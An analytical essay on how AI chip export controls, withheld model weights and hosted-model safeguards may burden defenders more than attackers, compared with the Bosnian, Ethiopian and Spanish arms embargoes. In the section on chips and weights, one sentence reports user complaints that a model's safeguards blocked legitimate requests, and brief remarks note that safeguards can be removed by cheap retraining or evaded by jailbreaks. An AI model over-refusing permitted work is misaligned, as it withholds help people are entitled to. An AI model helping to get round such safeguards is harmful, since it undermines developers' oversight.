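# Restrictions on AI chips and model weights: their unequal effects on defenders and attackers

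## What is restricted, and who counts as a defender

Governments and companies can restrict AI by withholding a few things: specialised chips, the files that make up a trained model, and permission to use a model that runs on someone else's servers. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Developers keep some of their strongest models from the general public and train most of the others to refuse requests that look dangerous. These restrictions usually aim to keep a capability from people who would do harm with it, but people who want to protect themselves often need the same capability and may lose it too.

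Governments outside a war can try to stop the fighting by banning the supply of weapons to everyone involved, as the United Nations Security Council did for Yugoslavia in 1991 with Resolution 713. Such an arms embargo applies the same rule to both sides, but if one starts with full depots and the other with almost nothing, it preserves that difference. A ban on an AI model that finds software flaws can also have unequal effects. It would take the model from both hackers looking for flaws to exploit and security teams trying to repair them first, but the wording of the ban doesn't determine which group would be hurt more by losing it.

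Both restrictions are even-handed in that their wording treats defenders and attackers alike, whatever their effects. The question is whether such restrictions burden people who defend themselves, or people with few resources, more than attackers.

### Chips, weights, hosted models and requests

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A government can stop a chip at the factory or the port. Once the chip is in a foreign data centre, it is hard to recover, though legal duties can still apply to it. Under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if the data centre begins to provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*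 (2026). The rule works only on owners who fear American penalties. Many users of compute own no chips and rent capacity in another company's data centre, which is usually called remote access, the term used in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The data centre can cut off a customer who rents, so rented compute is easier to withdraw than chips that a customer has bought.

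Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run it. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, change and run it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that publication is irreversible, because people can copy the files and pass them on indefinitely. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse or block requests judged dangerous. A little further training on new data is often enough to do this, and it costs little. Licence terms are a weak barrier. Özcan and colleagues point to the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A restriction on weights therefore has to come before release. Banning a model that has already been published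 will stop law-abiding users, such as hospitals and banks, but probably few others.

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers send it requests over the internet. Access to a capability crosses the border while the weights stay at home, as Reddie (2026) puts it in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The provider can monitor what customers ask and can cut off access at short notice. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable two models for all its customers when it received a government order on 12 June 2026. Cutting off access does not undo earlier use, however, so an intruder who has already found a flaw with the model's help still knows about it. The choice between hosting and publishing also currently differs partly by country. The leading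 American models are hosted and the leading Chinese ones are downloadable, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

The narrowest restriction blocks particular kinds of request, such as those for working attack code, but leaves the model open to customers. Providers can tighten or loosen these safeguards at any time, and can set them differently for different customers. For example, NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) describes Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model, sold to the public with safeguards as Fable and supplied to selected organisations with some safeguards lifted as Mythos. Safeguards can block legitimate requests and let harmful ones through. Anthropic reported complaints from many users that Fable's safeguards were too broad, and suspected that no current model could perfectly resist jailbreaks, which are methods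 of getting round the safeguards.

### How US export controls work

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge may go to foreign countries or persons. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), in the United States the State Department licenses weapons, the Treasury enforces sanctions, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military applications. AI chips belong to this last group. The bureau maintains the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a classification number. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the user and the use, and the bureau notes that most US commercial exports need none. When a licence is required, much depends on how officials review applications. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision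 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which eased the restriction without requiring a change to the list.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export. The regulations call this a "deemed export" and treat it as an export to the country where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence. Technology can be released through a conversation or by letting someone look at drawings. If an Indian engineer on a temporary visa reads controlled chip designs in California, her employer needs a licence whenever sending those designs to India would require one. According to the Bureau's *Deemed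 Exports FAQs*, the same rule covers tourists, students and diplomats, but not green card holders or people with refugee or asylum status.

The system treats the three AI inputs differently. Chips are on the list. A January 2025 rule added the weights of certain advanced models, but the government announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and the bureau removed the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry never covered open-weight models. The regulations generally do not apply to technology or software that someone has made public, for example by posting it on the internet, without limits on its further distribution.

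The rules for hosted models are less clear. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau held that remote use of cloud software is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. The order to Anthropic contradicts those opinions.

### Defender and attacker, rich and poor

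In war, the defender resists aggression and the attacker commits it. In computer security, the defender protects a system and the attacker breaks into it. An actor's resources are separate from its role as defender or attacker. They include money, skilled staff, industry, friendly governments and whatever else helps it get the restricted item or a substitute.

Debates about restriction often conflate these two contrasts and treat the defender as the weak party. Cremean, for example, writes that AI offers cheap ways to improve unsophisticated military technology and could level the playing field between rich and poor armed forces. That may well be right, but whether levelling helps the defender depends on whether the defender was the poorer side to begin with.

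Both defenders and attackers can be rich or poor. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software in the evenings is a poor defender. A large bank is a rich defender, as were most of the roughly 200 organisations, including the US government, that Anthropic had given access to its Mythos models by June 2026. The hacking unit of a state intelligence service is a rich attacker. It is also a sophisticated attacker, meaning a state agency or well-funded group that can obtain a restricted capability by other routes. A lone extortionist who works with free tools from the internet is a poor attacker, and also an opportunistic one, meaning one who uses mainly what is cheap and openly available. Attackers and defenders in wars vary in the same way. Russia had far larger forces than Ukraine when it invaded in 2022, whereas al-Qaeda had a tiny fraction of the United States' means when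 it attacked in 2001.

A restriction that mostly hurts people with little money can help defence when they are the attackers, such as extortionists targeting banks, but it can badly damage defence when they are the defenders, such as volunteers targeted by intruders who work for a state.

The labels "attacker" and "defender" are less firm in war than in computer security. The parties to a war usually dispute who the aggressor is, and Russia's president invoked the right of self-defence in the speech that announced the 2022 invasion. A state may also attack and defend at the same time. The US National Security Agency breaks into foreign networks and helps to protect American ones, so gaining or losing a tool affects both its attacks and its defence. Even an ordinary security team attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, and needs much the same software as an intruder to do so. It therefore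 makes sense to assign the roles separately for each conflict or break-in, rather than permanently to a state or company. When the roles are disputed, we can still work out which party lost more from a restriction. The dispute affects only the judgement of whether that result was bad.

### What makes an effect unequal

The first step in assessing a restriction is to compare what defenders and attackers can each do with it and without it, which shows how much capability each side loses. The second step is to determine whose loss changes the outcome more.

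Suppose a defending force needs 80 shells a day to hold a river crossing and has 100, while the attacker needs 200 a day to keep up its assault and has 600. An embargo halves both supplies. The defender now has 50 shells and cannot hold the crossing, while the attacker has 300 and can continue its assault. The outcome depended on how far each side's supply exceeded the minimum it needed. It could not have been predicted from the percentage each side lost (the same for both), the number of shells each lost (six times as many for the attacker), or the ratio between their supplies (six to one before and after).

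The same reasoning can be put more exactly. Let P(a, d) be the attacker's chance of success when the attacker has capability a and the defender has capability d. Write a₀ and d₀ for the capabilities without the restriction, and a₁ and d₁ for those with it. The effect of the restriction on the outcome is then

P(a₁, d₁) − P(a₀, d₀).

This number is positive if the defender's loss has mattered more and negative if the attacker's has. It is zero if the restriction has not changed the attacker's chance, however much either side has lost.

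A second invented case applies the formula to computer security. A hospital has 100 machines that intruders can reach. Using an AI model, its staff can check and repair all 100 each week. A criminal group uses the same model to try 20 machines a week, picked at random, and gets in if it tries one that the staff have not checked. A new rule then cuts everyone's use of the model by 40 per cent. The table also shows what would happen if the rule applied to only one side, to separate the effects of the two losses.

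| Who suffers the cut | Machines checked | Machines tried | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 20 | 0% |
| Attacker only | 100 | 12 | 0% |
| Defender only | 60 | 20 | over 99.9% |
| Both | 60 | 12 | about 99.9% |

Because the attacker needs only one gap, the defender has to cover every machine. In this case, a cut of two fifths ruins the defence but makes almost no difference to the attacking group, which loses eight attempts it did not need.

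Different numbers reverse the result. Suppose an intruder needs 50 hours of model time to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack and has 60, while a bank needs 50 hours to find and repair the flaw and has 500. Without the rule, either might finish first. The same 40 per cent cut leaves the intruder with 36 hours and the bank with 300, so only the bank can finish. The case for restriction rests on situations like this one, in which the attacker has little more than the minimum model time it needs and the defender has much more.

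The formula should compare what each side has under the restriction with what it would have had on the same date without it, not with what it had before, because prices fall and models improve whether or not a government acts. The values a₁ and d₁ must also include whatever each side obtains elsewhere. If the criminal group in the hospital case can switch to a downloaded model of similar quality, its 12 attempts go back up to 20, and the rule has cut only the hospital's capacity.

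One rule will usually affect many pairs of attackers and defenders. The 40 per cent cut protects the bank but exposes the hospital, so its overall effect depends on how many targets resemble each and how much harm each break-in causes.

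## The Bosnian arms embargo, 1991 to 1995

On 25 September 1991 the UN Security Council voted unanimously to ban all deliveries of weapons and military equipment to Yugoslavia. Two of the federation's six republics, Croatia and Slovenia, had declared independence in June, and the fighting in Croatia was at its height. Bosnia and Herzegovina, another republic, was still at peace. *Resolution 713* (1991) did not distinguish between the federal government in Belgrade and the republics that were trying to leave. The federal government welcomed the meeting, and its foreign minister addressed it. The resolution required the Secretary-General to consult the Yugoslav government before the Council changed the ban, but gave the republics no such role.

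Several observers warned at the time that the embargo would freeze each side's stock of weapons and so overwhelmingly benefit the Serbs, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999). The General Assembly requested the report because Bosnian Serb forces had overrun the town of Srebrenica in July 1995 and killed thousands of its men and boys. Kofi Annan, who submitted it as Secretary-General, had run the UN's peacekeeping department for much of the war, so its criticisms apply partly to him.

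In January 1992 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 727* (1992) reaffirmed the embargo and set its scope by reference to a report from the Secretary-General. At the UN General Assembly's *51st Meeting* (1994), Slovenia's ambassador said that the Council had extended the embargo to Yugoslavia's successor states in this period. Bosnia was therefore already under the embargo when the European Community recognised it on 6 April 1992, the day the war there began, and when the United States did so a day later.

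### What each side started with

The Serbs' advantage came mainly from the federal army. The United Nations report explains that Serbs dominated it and, to a lesser extent, the arms industry. When the army withdrew from Croatia under a ceasefire plan in early 1992, it moved large amounts of equipment into Bosnia, including heavy weapons in particular. It officially left Bosnia on 10 May, but the units made up of Bosnian nationals stayed behind. The Secretary-General warned that month that as many as 50,000 mostly Serb troops would remain with their weapons. Their commander, Ratko Mladić, took command of the new Bosnian Serb army, and Serbia kept supplying it with equipment, money and intelligence. According to a document in the files of the International Court of Justice, the federal army had also secretly given large quantities of arms to local Serb paramilitaries while claiming to prevent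 ethnic clashes.

The Bosnian government founded its army on 15 April 1992, more than a week into the war, from territorial defence units, police, paramilitaries and criminal gangs. The federal army had already taken most of the territorial defence's equipment during 1991. The new army had more men than any other force in the war, but they were poorly equipped and largely untrained. Foreign supporters could send it limited supplies through Croatia until April 1993, when fighting broke out between the Bosnian Croats and the Bosniacs (Bosnian Muslims), who made up most of the army.

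The Moscow Times' *Serbs Maintain Arms Superiority* gives wartime figures for the two armies, and The Independent gives them for the army of Serbia and Montenegro, which backed the Bosnian Serbs.

| Army | Troops | Tanks | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian government | 110,000 | 40 | 400 |
| Bosnian Serbs | 80,000 | 330 | 800 |
| Serbia and Montenegro | up to 90,000 | 1,300 | 2,000 |

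Vreme, a Belgrade magazine, also reports that the Bosnian Serbs inherited slightly more than 300 tanks, but it puts their rocket and tube artillery at 1,650 pieces. The two publications may have counted different things as artillery. By both publications' figures, the government had more soldiers than the Bosnian Serbs but about an eighth as many tanks. The gap in weapons was probably wider in 1992, before the government's army had captured or smuggled in many weapons.

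An arms embargo reduces what a side can import but not what it already owns. If a side would have imported an amount I without the embargo and still smuggles in C, the embargo reduces its supply by I − C. For the Bosnian Serbs, I was small because they had the federal army's equipment and a friendly state next door with arms factories. It was large for the Bosnian government, which had to get nearly all its heavy weapons from abroad. Even equal purchases would have helped the weaker side. If each army had been free to buy 200 tanks and had done so, the Serbs' advantage would have fallen from about eight to one (330 tanks to 40) to about two to one (530 to 240).

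An army uses up shells, fuel and guns, so an inherited advantage ought to shrink in a long war. In Bosnia it shrank slowly because the supply line from Serbia stayed open. The UN Security Council imposed economic sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro in May 1992, and Belgrade partly closed its border with Bosnia in 1994. But Sudan's delegate told the UN General Assembly that the 100 observers on that border could not guarantee to stop the flow of arms.

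The embargo does more to explain why the Serbs kept their early gains than how they made them. According to the United Nations report, the Serbs captured most of their territory in the first 60 days of the war, and about a million people lost their homes in that time. Even if the embargo had been lifted in April 1992, Bosnia could hardly have equipped and trained an army in time to prevent this. The embargo could have contributed to these losses only by keeping Bosnia from arming in the months before the war, when it was still a Yugoslav republic and might have struggled to buy heavy weapons anyway. By early 1993 the Bosnian Serbs held roughly 70 per cent of a country in which Serbs were 31 per cent of the population. For more than two years after that, the government had enough men to fight for the land but too few heavy weapons to retake much of it.

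### Whether the embargo was lawful

Bosnia's supporters argued that the embargo could not legally bind the country. The American senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan stated the case in full in *Law and the Arms Embargo* (1994). His argument, with its unstated steps filled in, runs as follows.

1. Bosnia became an independent state and a member of the United Nations in the spring of 1992.
2. It was the victim of an armed attack.
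3. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a member that suffers an armed attack keeps its right of self-defence until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain international peace and security.
4. The Council had not taken such measures.
5. The right of self-defence includes a right to obtain weapons from other states.
6. The Council has no power to override Article 51.
7. Resolution 713 therefore could not stop states from arming Bosnia.

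The first premise is fairly secure. *Peace-Keeping and Peace-Enforcement in the Republic of Bosnia and Herzegovina* (Weller, 1996) describes the findings of the Badinter Commission, which gave legal advice to the European Community's peace conference on Yugoslavia. The commission held that the republics could become fully sovereign within their existing borders, and it rejected the Serb claim that Serb areas of Croatia and Bosnia could secede in the same way. Weller was counsel for Bosnia, but the findings he describes come from the commission, which did not represent Bosnia.

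Moynihan saw no serious dispute about the second premise either. But the Red Cross viewed the war as partly an invasion by Yugoslavia and partly an internal conflict, and Article 51 applies less clearly to a rebellion than to an invasion. This objection probably doesn't justify the embargo, because Yugoslav federal troops had fought in Bosnia at the outset and their departure in May 1992 was largely cosmetic.

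Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. By mid-1993 the Council had imposed sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro, sent a peacekeeping force and declared six "safe areas", among them Srebrenica and Sarajevo. These steps suspended Bosnia's right of self-defence if "measures necessary" means whatever the Council considers necessary, but not if it means measures that restore peace, which they plainly had not done. Moynihan used the drafting history to support the second reading. In an early American draft of Article 51, from 1945, the right of self-defence began only after the Council had tried to act and failed. Cordell Hull, the former secretary of state, suggested that the right instead begin with the attack and last until the Council was keeping the peace.

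Moor (1994), in *The Republic of Bosnia-Herzegovina and Article 51*, reached a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Moor argued that the Council took on the responsibility for ending the war when it stopped Bosnia from defending itself, and so had to either enforce its resolutions immediately and effectively or lift the embargo.

Neither argument establishes who decides whether the Council has failed. If every state may decide for itself, a government that dislikes an embargo can declare that the Council has failed and start shipping weapons. But if only the Council may decide, Article 51 does not protect a state under attack when the Council judges wrongly.

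For the fifth premise, Moynihan relied on Article 51's protection of collective self-defence, the right of other states to help the victim. It would be strange if the Charter let those states send troops to Bosnia but not rifles. The victim's own right of self-defence would not be enough, because a state could keep the right to fight with the weapons it has while other states remain under a duty not to sell it more.

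Moynihan himself set out the case against the sixth premise. The Council had acted under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to peace, and Article 25 makes its decisions binding. The United States had voted for the embargo when it could have vetoed it. He answered that the United States had never agreed to let the Council both fail to keep the peace and forbid others to help the victim. He also complained that the veto made the embargo impossible to remove. This points to a general problem with open-ended bans. Under Resolution 713 the embargo lasted until the Council decided otherwise, so ending a measure that had passed easily in 1991 required a new majority and the consent of all five permanent members.

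Another argument rested on the law against genocide and didn't depend on how one reads Article 51. *A Memorial for Bosnia*, a legal brief from April 1994 (Qureshi, Michell and colleagues, 2010), cited evidence that the embargo had contributed to the government's inability to prevent acts of genocide on its territory.

### The Council vote and the World Court

On 29 June 1993 the Security Council voted on a draft resolution from members of the Non-Aligned Movement to exempt the Bosnian government from the embargo. Six members voted in favour, including Pakistan and the United States. None voted against, but nine abstained, including Britain, France, Russia and China. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the draft failed without a veto, although Moynihan blamed the great-power veto for keeping the embargo in place. The General Assembly later voted 109 to 0, with 57 abstentions, to urge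 the Council to exempt Bosnia. Such resolutions are recommendations, and the Council did not follow this one.

In March 1993 Bosnia also sued Yugoslavia (by then only Serbia and Montenegro) under the Genocide Convention at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. The International Court of Justice's *Application of Genocide Convention* (1993) lists the declarations Bosnia sought in the final judgment. Bosnia wanted the Court to declare, among other things, that it had the right to obtain weapons and troops from other states immediately, that states must read Resolution 713 in a way that did not impair its self-defence, and that the resolution must not be read as an embargo on Bosnia at all. Bosnia separately requested interim measures while the case was pending. In its order on that request, dated 13 September 1993, the Court kept to the Genocide Convention and held that it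 was not entitled to deal with broader claims. Bosnia also faced a practical difficulty because Yugoslavia was the only defendant, while the embargo bound every state that might have sold Bosnia arms.

Elihu Lauterpacht, the judge Bosnia had appointed for this case, considered in *Separate Opinion of Judge Lauterpacht* (1993) whether a Security Council resolution can remain binding if it conflicts with a rule as fundamental as the ban on genocide. He raised the possibility that UN members had become free to disregard the embargo, though he doubted that they were obliged to send weapons. The Court as a whole never ruled on the question.

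### The case for keeping the embargo

Governments that wanted to keep the embargo mainly warned about the likely consequences of lifting it. In the June 1993 debate, France said that exempting one side would disastrously interfere with the Geneva peace talks. Britain wanted to secure the safe areas first, with 7,500 more peacekeepers and the threat of air strikes. At the UN Security Council's *3454th Meeting* (1994), Argentina argued that lifting the ban would risk escalating the war, imply that diplomacy had been futile and endanger the peacekeepers. Countries had contributed troops on the understanding that the force would be neutral.

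Moynihan also answered objections that the Serbs might attack harder, that the Bosnian government might hold out for better terms, and that other states might use the precedent to break the embargoes on Iraq, Serbia and Libya. Opponents also feared that open deliveries to Sarajevo would lead new suppliers to arm the Serbs.

Perhaps the best of these arguments was that ending the embargo risked a Serb attack. Tanks and artillery take months to deliver, and their crews take longer to train, so announcing the end of the embargo would have given the Serbs a reason to attack before the weapons arrived. The peacekeepers might well have left at the same time. Someone could accept the legal argument for ending the embargo and still expect that ending it would get people killed.

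Bosnia's ambassador, Muhamed Sacirbey, told the UN Security Council that the embargo had applied to victim and aggressor alike and had not brought peace. He also objected to keeping it for the sake of the peacekeepers' safety. He said their neutrality supported a status quo that was gradually destroying his country, and that some of their fuel ended up serving the Serb war effort. He was clearly right that the embargo had failed in its stated purpose. Its failure didn't prove that lifting it would work better, but it weakened the claim that the embargo was a step towards a settlement.

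The British and French position also assumed that outsiders would protect people whom they would not allow to arm. That assumption proved wrong at Srebrenica. Under agreements in 1993 the Bosniac fighters there gave up some of their weapons. UN headquarters had wanted the Serbs to withdraw their heavy weapons first, but the Serbs never did. In July 1995 about 2,000 Serbs attacked with armour and artillery. The Dutch peacekeepers had 150 fighting men, who never fired directly at the attackers. The Bosniacs asked for their weapons back, but the UN force refused because, as one commander explained, defending the enclave was the force's responsibility and not theirs. According to the United Nations report, the weapons, which were few and poor, would probably not have changed the outcome, but the refusal was particularly ill-advised given the force's own reluctance to fight.

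### How the war ended

Weapons got past the embargo for years. *Arms embargo*, a highly critical retrospective by the Brussels news site Bruxelles2, lists German-made anti-tank rocket launchers, Hungarian assault rifles and American Stinger missiles among those that went to Croats and Bosnians. In 1994 the United States officially withdrew from the joint system for enforcing the embargo, which caused a crisis in NATO. In 1995 Congress voted to end the embargo on the Bosnian army unilaterally, but President Clinton vetoed the measure. The embargo therefore remained in force until the peace settlement. SIPRI's *UN arms embargo on Yugoslavia (FRY)* dates its suspension to November 1995 and its formal end to October 1996.

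Croatia and Bosnia were both short of heavy weapons in 1991, but the embargo came to restrict Bosnia more because Croatia had more ways to smuggle weapons in. Croatia has a long coast and its government controlled most of its borders, whereas Bosnia's main supply route ran through Croatia. That route depended on relations between Bosniacs and Croats, who fought each other in 1993 and made peace in 1994. By August 1995, Croatia had MiG-21 aircraft and tanks with laser warning systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bosnia Seen as Ill Prepared for End of Arms Embargo* (1995). Bosnia had also enlarged its arsenal, but serious gaps remained.

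The United Nations report describes the last months of the war in fairly close detail. Before the fall of Srebrenica, the Bosnian army tried to break the siege of Sarajevo, but the Serbs drove it back. On 29 July, Croat forces captured the towns of Glamoč and Grahovo in western Bosnia. On 4 August, Croatia launched Operation Storm against the Krajina, the part of its territory that Serbs had held since 1991. Within three days, it had largely destroyed the Serb administration there. This relieved the pressure on Bihać, an enclave in north-western Bosnia, and the Bosnian government's Fifth Corps immediately attacked from there.

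On 28 August 1995 a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market, and two days later NATO began a bombing campaign. Its aircraft flew more than 3,000 sorties and attacked more than 60 targets. In September, Croatian and Bosnian government forces advanced quickly in western Bosnia. The Serbs' share of Bosnian territory fell from about 70 per cent at the end of July to about 49 per cent on 22 September. A ceasefire took effect on 12 October, and the parties agreed on peace terms at Dayton, Ohio, on 21 November.

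### Arms, bombing and the Croatian army

Croatia's army won the first big victories over the Serbs in 1995 without NATO's campaign, which began more than three weeks after Glamoč, Grahovo and the Krajina had fallen. These victories followed years of successful smuggling, so they are good evidence that evading the embargo changed the war. They are weaker evidence of what weapons alone would have done for Bosnia, because Croatia was a functioning state that could train and supply an army behind its own lines.

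The Bosnian army did less well when it fought alone. Its Fifth Corps began a major offensive near Bihać in October 1994, and Serb forces then attacked the enclave. The attempt to break out of Sarajevo in 1995 also failed. The Moscow Times reported that Serb forces had often reversed the government's gains by bringing up more heavy guns. The covert supplies evidently helped the government stay in the war and attack, but it remained short of the tanks and artillery it needed to hold ground.

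The bombing mattered most at Sarajevo, where it hit the air defences and ammunition stores of the surrounding Serb forces. The heavy guns of a UN rapid reaction force shelled Serb positions at the same time. The first direct road out of the city opened to civilian traffic on 3 September. In western Bosnia, the effects of bombing and ground attack are much harder to tell apart because the Serbs faced both at once. Mladić claimed that neither the Bosniacs nor the Croats could threaten his side without NATO and the UN's guns. He had an interest in saying so, and the Croatian victories of the previous month are evidence against his claim. But the bombing may have sped up the September advances.

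American diplomacy, as well as the strength of each army, affected where the armies stopped and therefore the map at Dayton. On 17 September, Richard Holbrooke, the chief US negotiator, urged Croatia's president to take three more towns before the talks on territory, but not to take Banja Luka, the largest Bosnian Serb city. He argued that it would be easier to keep land the army had already won than to get the Serbs to give up land in negotiations.

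The war only partly tests the predictions of those who wanted to keep the embargo, because the Council never lifted it during the fighting. Their claim that more weapons would prolong the war looks doubtful. The side short of heavy weapons grew stronger, and the war ended within about a year after the United States stopped enforcing the embargo. Bruxelles2 concludes that the embargo delayed the end of the war by one or two years and caused thousands more victims. It gives no calculation, and any calculation would depend on guesses about how soon Croatia's army could have been ready and whether NATO would have bombed earlier.

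The prediction of escalation was partly right. A shift in the balance of arms helped to end the war, but civilians on the losing side suffered heavily. About 200,000 Serbs fled their homes in Croatia during and just after Operation Storm, and the victorious Croats violently abused many of those who stayed. Another 90,000 Serbs and 25,000 Bosniacs lost their homes in the final phase of the war in Bosnia.

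The peacekeepers were in danger even with the embargo in force. The Serbs took many of them hostage in May and June 1995, after air strikes around Sarajevo. The UN commander waited for his last exposed troops to leave Serb-held territory before the August campaign, and the Serbs' military response was relatively light. This suggests that lifting the embargo might also have been manageable if the UN had moved its troops first, though a withdrawal would have left many civilians without aid. New suppliers had already come in secretly despite the embargo.

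### The Secretary-General's verdict

Kofi Annan's 1999 United Nations report concluded that the embargo "did little more than freeze in place the military balance". It said this left the Serbs overwhelmingly dominant and "effectively deprived" Bosnia of its right to self-defence under the UN Charter. This is a political judgement, not a court ruling, and it came four years after the war ended, but it carries weight as an admission by the head of the organisation that imposed the embargo.

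The word "freeze" describes the intention of Resolution 713 better than its results. Serbia kept supplying the Bosnian Serbs, and Croatia rearmed. The Bosnian government's arsenal came closest to being frozen, but even it grew.

Annan wrote that imposing the embargo in 1991 was not necessarily a mistake, since Bosnia was not yet a member of the United Nations. But once Bosnia had joined, he argued, the states that kept the embargo in place surely had some duty to protect it, and they failed to do so. Elsewhere in the report he wrote that outsiders who promise protection but will not provide the means for it should not hinder people's ability to defend themselves. On this reasoning, the embargo might have been defensible if the Council's members had been willing to use force for Bosnia in 1992, as NATO did in August 1995.

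## What other arms embargoes did to the balance between the sides

Resolution 713's effect on each side in Bosnia depended on the arms that side already held, its own arms industry, its other suppliers, and its access to them by land or sea. The same four factors matter in any war under an embargo. In four other wars, a ban or cut-off also hurt one side more than the other, but the side hurt more was not always the weaker one or the defender.

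### Ethiopia and Italy, 1935

Ethiopia's case is the closest of the four to Bosnia's. In the summer of 1935, as Italy gathered troops in its colonies of Eritrea and Somaliland, Britain and France stopped licensing arms exports to both Italy and Ethiopia. Italy invaded on 3 October. Two days later the United States banned arms sales to both countries under its new Neutrality Act.

Italy made its own aircraft, tanks and poison gas, so it barely needed foreign weapons. Ethiopia had almost no arms industry and about a dozen aircraft, and most of its soldiers carried rifles, many of them obsolete. It had no coast, and its main route to the sea was a railway to the French-held port of Djibouti. France restricted the arms traffic there because it wanted Italy as an ally against Germany. Italy could ship men and supplies through the Suez Canal, which Britain left open.

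The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, named Italy as the aggressor within days of the invasion. On 11 October its members agreed to stop selling arms to Italy and to allow sales to Ethiopia again. The embargo now applied only to the attacker, but Italy could do without imported arms, and Ethiopia had little money and few ways to bring weapons in. The League also left oil off its list of sanctions, although Italy had to import it.

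Italian forces took Addis Ababa in May 1936. Ethiopia would probably have lost even without the embargo, since a few months of unrestricted arms purchases would hardly have given it an air force. The embargo hurt Ethiopia far more than Italy, but it could raise Italy's chance of winning only a little because that chance was already so high.

### Spain, 1936 to 1939

In Spain the defending side started out richer. In July 1936 a group of army officers, soon led by Francisco Franco, rebelled against the elected government of the Spanish Republic. According to *War and Economics* (Martín-Aceña, Martínez Ruiz and Pons, 2010), the government kept about 60 per cent of the population, practically the entire industrial base, and the Bank of Spain's gold, worth about $715 million. The rebels had almost no factories for military supplies and relied on donations and loans. But Spain could not make the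 weapons for a long war, so both sides had to import them.

France proposed that other countries arm neither side, and Britain immediately supported this. Nearly every European government joined the Non-Intervention Agreement in August and September 1936. Martín-Aceña and colleagues count 34 signatories, but historians more often give 27. Germany, Italy and Portugal signed it and went on helping the rebels, according to *International Context*, from the Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War.

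The Soviet Union also signed and at first complied. Stalin decided to arm the Republic only at the end of September, according to *Soviet T-26 tank*, from the Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War. By then the rebels had been receiving German and Italian help for two months and were advancing quickly on Madrid. The museum's *Italian Cr-32 plane* records that 27 Italian fighter planes arrived on 7 August.

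Over the whole war, Italy sent Franco 763 aircraft, nearly 2,000 artillery pieces and more than 60,000 troops, and Germany sent several hundred more aircraft, according to Military History Matters' *The Spanish Civil War*. It puts Soviet aid to the Republic at up to 1,000 aircraft, at least 300 tanks and 1,200 to 1,500 artillery pieces, although the Soviet archives conflict. Martín-Aceña and colleagues judge that Soviet equipment never matched the German and Italian deliveries in quantity or quality.

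The routes into Spain also favoured the rebels, who had a friendly border with Portugal. France opened and closed its border to arms for the Republic several times. Italy turned Mallorca into an air and naval base and used it to obstruct ships carrying weapons, fuel and food to the Republic.

### Oil on credit

Germany and Italy could not supply Franco with oil because they imported their own. Hochschild's *The Untold Story of the Texaco Oil Tycoon Who Loved Fascism* describes how Texaco, an American company, supplied it instead. Texaco had signed a contract in 1935 to supply the Republic, but after the coup its chief executive, Torkild Rieber, an admirer of Hitler, switched to supplying the rebels. When the rebels said they were short of cash, he telegraphed them not to worry about paying. Texaco sold them at least $20 million worth of oil during the war. Its own tankers made 225 trips to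 Spain, and ships it chartered made another 156.

According to Hochschild, American neutrality law banned American ships from carrying such cargo to a country at war, and banned giving that country credit. The rebels had no tankers and little money, so strict enforcement would have hurt them badly. Texaco's captains got round the shipping rule by leaving Texas with papers for Antwerp, Rotterdam or Amsterdam, then opening sealed orders at sea that redirected them to rebel ports. The credit was nominally for 90 days, but a rebel oil official later said his side paid when it could. The historian Guillem Martínez Molinos found in the archives of Franco's oil monopoly that Texaco had not charged for transport. The company was eventually fined $22,000 for giving credit, about 0.1% of its sales.

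Other American companies sold on credit too. According to the Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War's *Texaco and Ford*, Ford, General Motors and Studebaker supplied the rebels with more than 10,000 trucks.

Texaco's credit probably mattered most early in the war. Caruana and Rockoff (2006), in *An Elephant in the Garden*, note that Franco later earned hard currency by exporting raw materials and used it to buy American oil. With cash he might have found another seller. The oil's price was equal to less than 3 per cent of the roughly $760 million that Franco obtained abroad, but his aircraft and trucks could not move without fuel, so price is a poor measure of its military value.

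A later episode gives some idea of what a real oil embargo might have done. In August 1940 Britain and the United States cut off Spain's oil for about five weeks, partly to keep Franco from joining Germany in the Second World War. The British navy controlled the sea routes, so Spain could not get oil elsewhere, and its government was soon alarmed. Caruana and Rockoff consider this embargo surprisingly successful. The same pressure might not have stopped Franco in 1936, because giving up a war he was already fighting would have been harder than staying out of one. But it would have made his campaign much harder to supply.

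Texaco's Paris office also collected reports on tankers bound for the Republic and passed information to the rebels. On 2 July 1937 it reported that the *Campoamor*, a tanker due to deliver 10,000 tons of aviation fuel, was in a port near Bordeaux and that much of its crew went ashore almost every evening. Four days later an armed rebel party boarded the ship at night and took it to a port held by Franco.

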